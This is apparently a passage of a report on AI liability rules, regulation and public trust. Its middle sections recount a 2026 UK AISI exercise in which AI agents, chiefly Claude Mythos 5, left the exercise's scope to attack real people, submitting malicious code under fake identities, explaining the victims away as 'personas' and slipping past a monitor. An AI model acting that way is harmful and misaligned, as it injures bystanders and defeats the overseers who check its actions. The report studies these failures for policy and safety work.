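Lay people and experts would disagree most about the second question. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. If one bottle in 200,000 explodes, that bottle is defective, however good the others are. Many people would probably see the chatbot's dangerous answer the same way. But a faulty bottle differs physically from the sound ones, whereas every user of the chatbot gets the same weights, so the chatbot is defective for all of them or for none. A specialist might instead compare it to a medicine with a rare side effect, and argue that nobody is entitled to expect a system that talks freely about health to be right every time.

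Both comparisons are reasonable, and the directive does not choose between them. The court would probably ask what else the company could have sold. It could have added a separate program to recognise most questions about doses and reply with approved text, which would not require any guarantee about the model. If that was feasible, the public may well be entitled to expect it, and the lay view is justified even though the specialist is right about the model. If the product were proved defective, a court could also treat other products in the same series as defective.

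The defence based on scientific knowledge would probably fail. The company might say that nobody could have predicted this particular answer, and specialists would agree. But the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and chatbots have been known for years to sometimes give false medical advice. A larger set of tests would probably have exposed the fault before launch, and within days of launch the company could have found several examples on its own servers. The defence is better suited to kinds of failure that science has not yet recognised, and is of little use when the failure is a rare instance of a known kind.

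The company's test records still matter, because disclosing them avoids one presumption against it and because they are evidence of how safe the chatbot was overall. Hindsight has less influence than in a negligence case, because the court doesn't have to reconstruct what a careful company would have done. But it could still affect the court's decision about what the public was entitled to expect, since a judge who has seen the injury may find it hard to accept that any such answer was tolerable.

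### Rules about procedure

Other rules require developers to follow certain procedures, whatever the results. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act as adopted, the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026.

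California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It covers risks that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. One of the listed causes is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, so the legislators allowed for the possibility that developers lose control. They still assumed that a developer can look for such dangers, write down its plans and follow them.

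The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, requires less. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that it concerns AI in general, despite its name. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord refers only vaguely to future laws, and that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

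In December the six companies agreed on deadlines, with SpaceX replacing xAI, which it now owns (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. A company could meet every deadline without making its model any more predictable. The pledges are also voluntary, and they set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

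The user in the hypothetical case would get no compensation under any of these three sets of rules. One injury is far below the threshold in SB 53, and the company's documented tests might be what the rules require. But procedural rules can affect a later claim for compensation. If the company had broken a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, a European court would presume that the chatbot was defective. Whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such requirements is debatable. A broken promise under the White House accord would not trigger the presumption, because the accord is not law.

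### Arguments for and against strict liability

The main argument for strict liability is that it makes the dispute about control less important. If specialists are right that some harmful answers are unavoidable, somebody has to bear the cost of the harm. The company earns money from all 200,000 conversations and can spread it across them through prices or insurance, whereas the injured user can't. A negligence rule would leave that user with nothing whenever the company had been careful.

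Strict liability can also encourage precautions that a court would overlook. Suppose a company's model gives five dangerous answers a day, and one in 100 of them leads to an injury costing €40,000. The injuries then cost about €730,000 a year. If the company has to pay for them all, it has a reason to buy a €300,000 filter that would prevent half of them. Under a negligence rule, it has that reason only if it expects a claimant to discover that the filter was feasible and persuade a court that the company should have used it. Claimants and courts would miss many such precautions because outsiders know little about how models work.

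Critics can use the same figures to argue that the company would pay for the harm its chatbot does but capture only part of the benefit from its good answers. The company might find it cheapest to refuse all health questions, which would avoid these injuries but leave many people without useful advice. The costs would also be hard to predict and could be hardest on small companies. Reed Smith advises businesses to review whether their insurance covers software, lost data and psychological injury. Many people also think it unfair to make a company pay when it has done everything anyone could reasonably ask.

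The directive partly addresses the last two objections. It makes a company liable for an injury involving its chatbot only if the chatbot was defective, and in most countries the knowledge defence protects the company from liability for undiscoverable faults. This compromise also weakens the case for the directive, because deciding how safe the public may expect a chatbot to be reopens much of the argument about what its maker could have done.

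Compensation is also a poor remedy for the largest risks. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and the threat of bankruptcy is the same however many victims there are. This is a good reason to require tests and incident reports before anything goes wrong, even from developers who will owe compensation afterwards. Liability works better for injuries like the one in the example, which are rare for each user, fairly common across all users, and small enough for a company to pay for.

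### What the public wants

In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2025, 58 per cent of US adults and 56 per cent of AI experts were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. The two groups disagreed about much else. In a Future of Life Institute survey from the same year, 73 per cent of adults wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Respondents to that survey first read warnings from critics, which may have raised these figures.

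"Proven safe and controllable" is close to a demand for a guarantee, which no amount of testing can provide for a language model. Respondents may have meant something looser, such as the evidence people expect for a new medicine. The poll questions were about regulation in general, so the results do not show whether people would rather make companies pay for harm or follow procedures.

People can favour stricter rules whether they think developers have full control or very little. Someone who thinks a company can rule out every error will see each failure as carelessness and want the company to pay. But a person who thinks errors are unavoidable may also want it to pay, because otherwise people harmed by careful companies would get no compensation. Mistaken beliefs about control might have more effect on people's views of procedural rules. Someone who thinks programmers can simply delete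 a bad answer may see little point in audits and incident reports.

The Future of Life Institute's survey comes closest to testing this, but its quiz covered what AI can do rather than what developers can control. The surveys that asked people how chatbots produce their answers reported no link between people's responses and the rules they preferred. A pollster could test this by describing the medicine case, asking whether the company could have ruled out the answer, and then asking whether it should pay if its tests had been thorough.

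## How failures change trust in AI systems and their makers

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

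### Who controlled what

The institute wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking and gave the agents internet access. Mythos 5 therefore did not break out of a sealed environment. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet. It wrote that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but similar behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

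Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and a general security alert revealed them on 28 July, after which staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute could therefore have prevented the attack by restricting the agents, and it conceded that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic had a different kind of control because it had trained the model, but that training had failed to steer the model away from attacking a stranger.

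Anthropic's public emphasis shifted from the test to the model's conduct as it learned more. Its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

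### Telling the model that its target was real

In its written reasoning during the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

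Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary to stay within the amount of text the model can process. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. In one test, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the outside world's responses so that nobody could be harmed. In another, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

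With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every sample.

A language model can say correctly that an action would hurt someone and still take that action during a long task. Most people would expect the knowledge to prevent the action. A paintball player who learns that the figure ahead is a passer-by will stop shooting, and one who says "that would hurt a passer-by" and then fires looks malicious. People who think of a chatbot as ordinary software would expect the same, since a program with the right data and a rule against harming people should apply the rule. But a model's answer to a question and its next action in a long task are continuations of different texts, so training can make its answers reliable without doing the same for its actions. Järviniemi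 and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, which they could not check without details of Anthropic's training.

A direct order worked much better than the facts alone. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 samples (12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 31 per cent). So people who think the institute should have forbidden such attacks are partly right, although a ban would not have guaranteed that the model stopped. A ban may also work better than this figure suggests, because operators usually put limits in the system prompt or the user's message rather than in a summary, and this summary contained contradictory statements.

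The researchers also examined how the model justified its claim that the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the claim that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to continue the task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning a bias in the text the model produces, whether or not the model wants anything.

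### Eight models in the same position

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also sorted the reasons the models gave in their written reasoning for holding back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
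| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom do not justify the same trust, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical difficulties it met or predicted. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further.

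The improvement in Anthropic's later models is encouraging but hard to interpret. Mythos 5 suggested that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may have become safer, or only better at recognising safety tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for another reason: in 89 per cent of runs, it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. All the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, so the rates are weak evidence of how these models behave when they answer emails or write reports.

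### What expert trust rests on

Shortly before the institute published these findings, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's own case for trusting its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It based this conclusion on the claims that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from known problems.

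In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

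In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. A lay reader will probably take the low-risk finding as praise for Anthropic's control of its models, but it is closer to a judgment that the models cannot yet do serious harm. That judgment may be well founded, but it depends on what the models have access to and has to be reconsidered as they become more capable.

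The institute's findings add to doubts about monitoring, a common safeguard in which one AI system reads another's actions and reasoning and flags anything suspicious. In a separate incident at Anthropic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Expert trust also depends on evidence that few people can see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A reader therefore has to trust METR's judgment as well as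 Anthropic's candour. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on those tests.

### Three ways to lose trust after an error

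Lay people rarely read risk reports and usually form their opinions from failures they have seen or heard about. Three groups of experiments on such failures seem to contradict each other.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, usually their own. In some studies the task was to predict from their applications how well business students had done, and in others to rank American states by number of airline passengers. Before choosing, participants saw the model's forecasts and results, the human's, both or neither. Their pay depended on the forecaster they picked. The humans' errors were 15 to 97 per cent larger than the model's. Yet people who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who had not. This was true even of those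 who had seen it beat the human.

Participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. That belief was reasonable for a fixed formula, but it could not justify choosing the human forecaster, who made larger errors.

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) told participants that an AI system or a human official had made a mistake in a public service, such as allocating government benefits, then asked them to judge a different AI system or official. Across 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants, one AI system's failure lowered expectations of another more than one official's failure lowered expectations of another official. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems are much more alike than people are, rather than to a general dislike of algorithms.

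The third result looks more favourable to companies. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments that described a brand whose error had harmed customers and varied whether an algorithm or a person had made it. People reacted less negatively to the brand when an algorithm was at fault. They saw the algorithm as having less of a mind of its own, and so as less responsible for the harm, which led them to judge the brand less harshly.

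These findings are compatible because each concerns trust in something different. Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people would rely on the same system again, Longoni and colleagues measured what people expected of other systems, and Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi measured how people felt about the company. After an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, a customer might stop using it, become suspicious of every other company's chatbot and still think fairly well of the airline. If so, competitors bear part of the harm from a careless company's failure.

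However, the milder reaction to brands may not extend to chatbots. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that it weakened when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, did a subjective task or interacted with customers. A customer support bot called "Sam" seems human, uses machine learning and interacts with customers, and its tasks are often subjective. They also compared an algorithm with a human employee of the same brand, so their finding does not conflict with the high blame ratings that people gave AI developers in the bank experiments, where the stories also described what the developer had done wrong.

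### When one failure is evidence about another system

Whether it is a mistake to generalise from one AI failure depends on what the systems have in common. Everyone using the same version of a chatbot gets replies from the same weights, so a fault in one conversation is much better evidence about the next than one clerk's error is about another clerk. Distrusting another company's chatbot may also be sensible if both companies license the same model, though customers usually can't tell whether they do.

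The institute's figures justify only limited generalisation from one model to another. Six of the eight models it tested tried to deliver malicious code at least occasionally, so someone who became warier of all AI agents after reading about Mythos 5 had some reason to. But the rates ranged from zero to 60 per cent, and they differed widely even between models from the same company. Treating all models alike would be a bigger error than treating all human officials alike.

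People can also misjudge what a model's failure on one task means for its performance on another. Someone who fails an easy mathematics question will probably fail a harder one, and Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect the same of AI. In the researchers' tests, however, how hard a question was for humans did not predict whether the AI would get it right. People may therefore trust a model too little after a silly mistake and too much after an impressive answer to a hard question.

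The replay of the Mythos 5 attack involved a related and potentially more dangerous error, which is to judge how a model will act by what it says is right. Mythos 5 would have given a reassuring answer if someone had asked whether it was wrong to attack a stranger's software. That answer would have been almost no evidence of how it would act, although the same answer from a person would be at least some evidence. A company that chose an agent by interviewing it would have learned little about what it would do on a long task.

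### Apologies, explanations and promised fixes

Research on trust between people suggests that the right response to a failure depends on what the failure seems to reveal. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues found that apologising repaired trust better than denial when the accusation was about competence, but denial worked better when the accusation was about integrity. But when evidence of guilt emerged later, people who had apologised did better than those who had denied it.

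AI companies can describe a failure as a technical slip or as a fault in the model's character. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticism of a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress about earlier incidents involving a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic wrote that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. It later retreated from that claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration was real, but Anthropic's own investigations made it harder to treat the models' conduct as incidental, as the company had asked readers to do.

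Chatbots also apologise for their own errors. In a preregistered 2025 study, *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people pairs of chatbot apologies for biased, invented or factually wrong answers. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error to routine or empathetic ones, but they preferred empathetic apologies for biased answers and had no clear preference for invented answers. The study did not measure whether participants would believe the chatbot's next answer. The chatbot also generates the explanation of its error, which may be as unreliable as the original answer.

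Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that kept making mistakes and then apologised, explained, promised to do better or denied the problem. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denial was consistently the least effective. Promises are especially risky for the maker of a language model, who can usually make a fault rarer but cannot rule it out. Another failure will look like a broken promise even if the fix has cut the failure rate by 90%.

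Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also tested what a brand might say about supervision after an algorithm makes an error. They advise companies to publicise technological supervision but to be cautious about publicising human supervision, even though it may do more to fix the problem. Perhaps people think a human supervisor should have caught the error. The July test fits this advice poorly, because the safeguard that worked best was a sceptical human maintainer.

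### Admitting limited control beforehand

Public trust in those responsible for AI was already low before the incidents of 2025 and 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2024, 59 per cent of US adults and 55 per cent of AI experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Similarly, 62 per cent of adults and 53 per cent of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The two groups gave similar answers, which suggests that knowing how models work does not make experts much more trusting of the companies that build them.

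A company that admits its limits may lose some trust at once in exchange for keeping more of it later. Suppose that a customer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a company's published error rate is accurate, and that if it is not, the true rate is one error in 20 answers. One company publishes a rate of 1 in 10,000 and another a rate of 1 in 100. The customer then sees at least one error in 20 answers. The chance of this is about 0.2 per cent at the first company's published rate, 18 per cent at the second's, and 64 per cent if the true rate is 1 in 20. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the published figure was accurate becomes

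First company: (0.8 × 0.002) / (0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.64) ≈ 0.01

Second company: (0.8 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.64) ≈ 0.53

The customer now has almost no reason to believe the first company, but still has slightly more reason to believe the second than to doubt it. The second company loses sales before any failure, because anyone who needs an error rate below 1 in 100 will not use its product. For customers, the purpose of the information is to help them make that choice.

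The benefit depends on how specific the admission is. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" is true at almost any error rate, so no failure can prove it wrong, but it gives users very little guidance on how far to rely on the product. General statements about the field have the same problem. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) observes that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended". This is accurate, but it would be equally accurate whether a model misbehaved once a day or once a decade.

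People do not follow Bayes' rule this closely, and the experimental evidence on admissions is indirect. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people rated an organisation as more credible when it disclosed a crisis before anyone else did, which public relations scholars call "stealing thunder". Those who found the organisation more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe. This supports prompt disclosure of a failure that has already happened, such as the institute's report a week after it discovered the attack. It is weaker evidence for warning people about failures that may never happen.

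Candour seems to increase trust among at least some well-informed readers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic for disclosing alarming facts it could have kept to itself, including that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. A reader who follows the field closely knows that other companies may have similar problems they have not disclosed, but someone who sees only a headline about the disclosure may conclude that Anthropic is the most dangerous AI company. The Record reported in August that similar disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic had "rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability".

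An admission can also become evidence in court, as OpenAI's statement about long conversations did in the *Raine* case. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague warnings, even when a precise one would better serve its customers and its own credibility after a failure. Rules requiring every developer to report incidents would reduce the harm a company suffers for admitting problems, because the public could compare companies by their records rather than by how much each chose to disclose.
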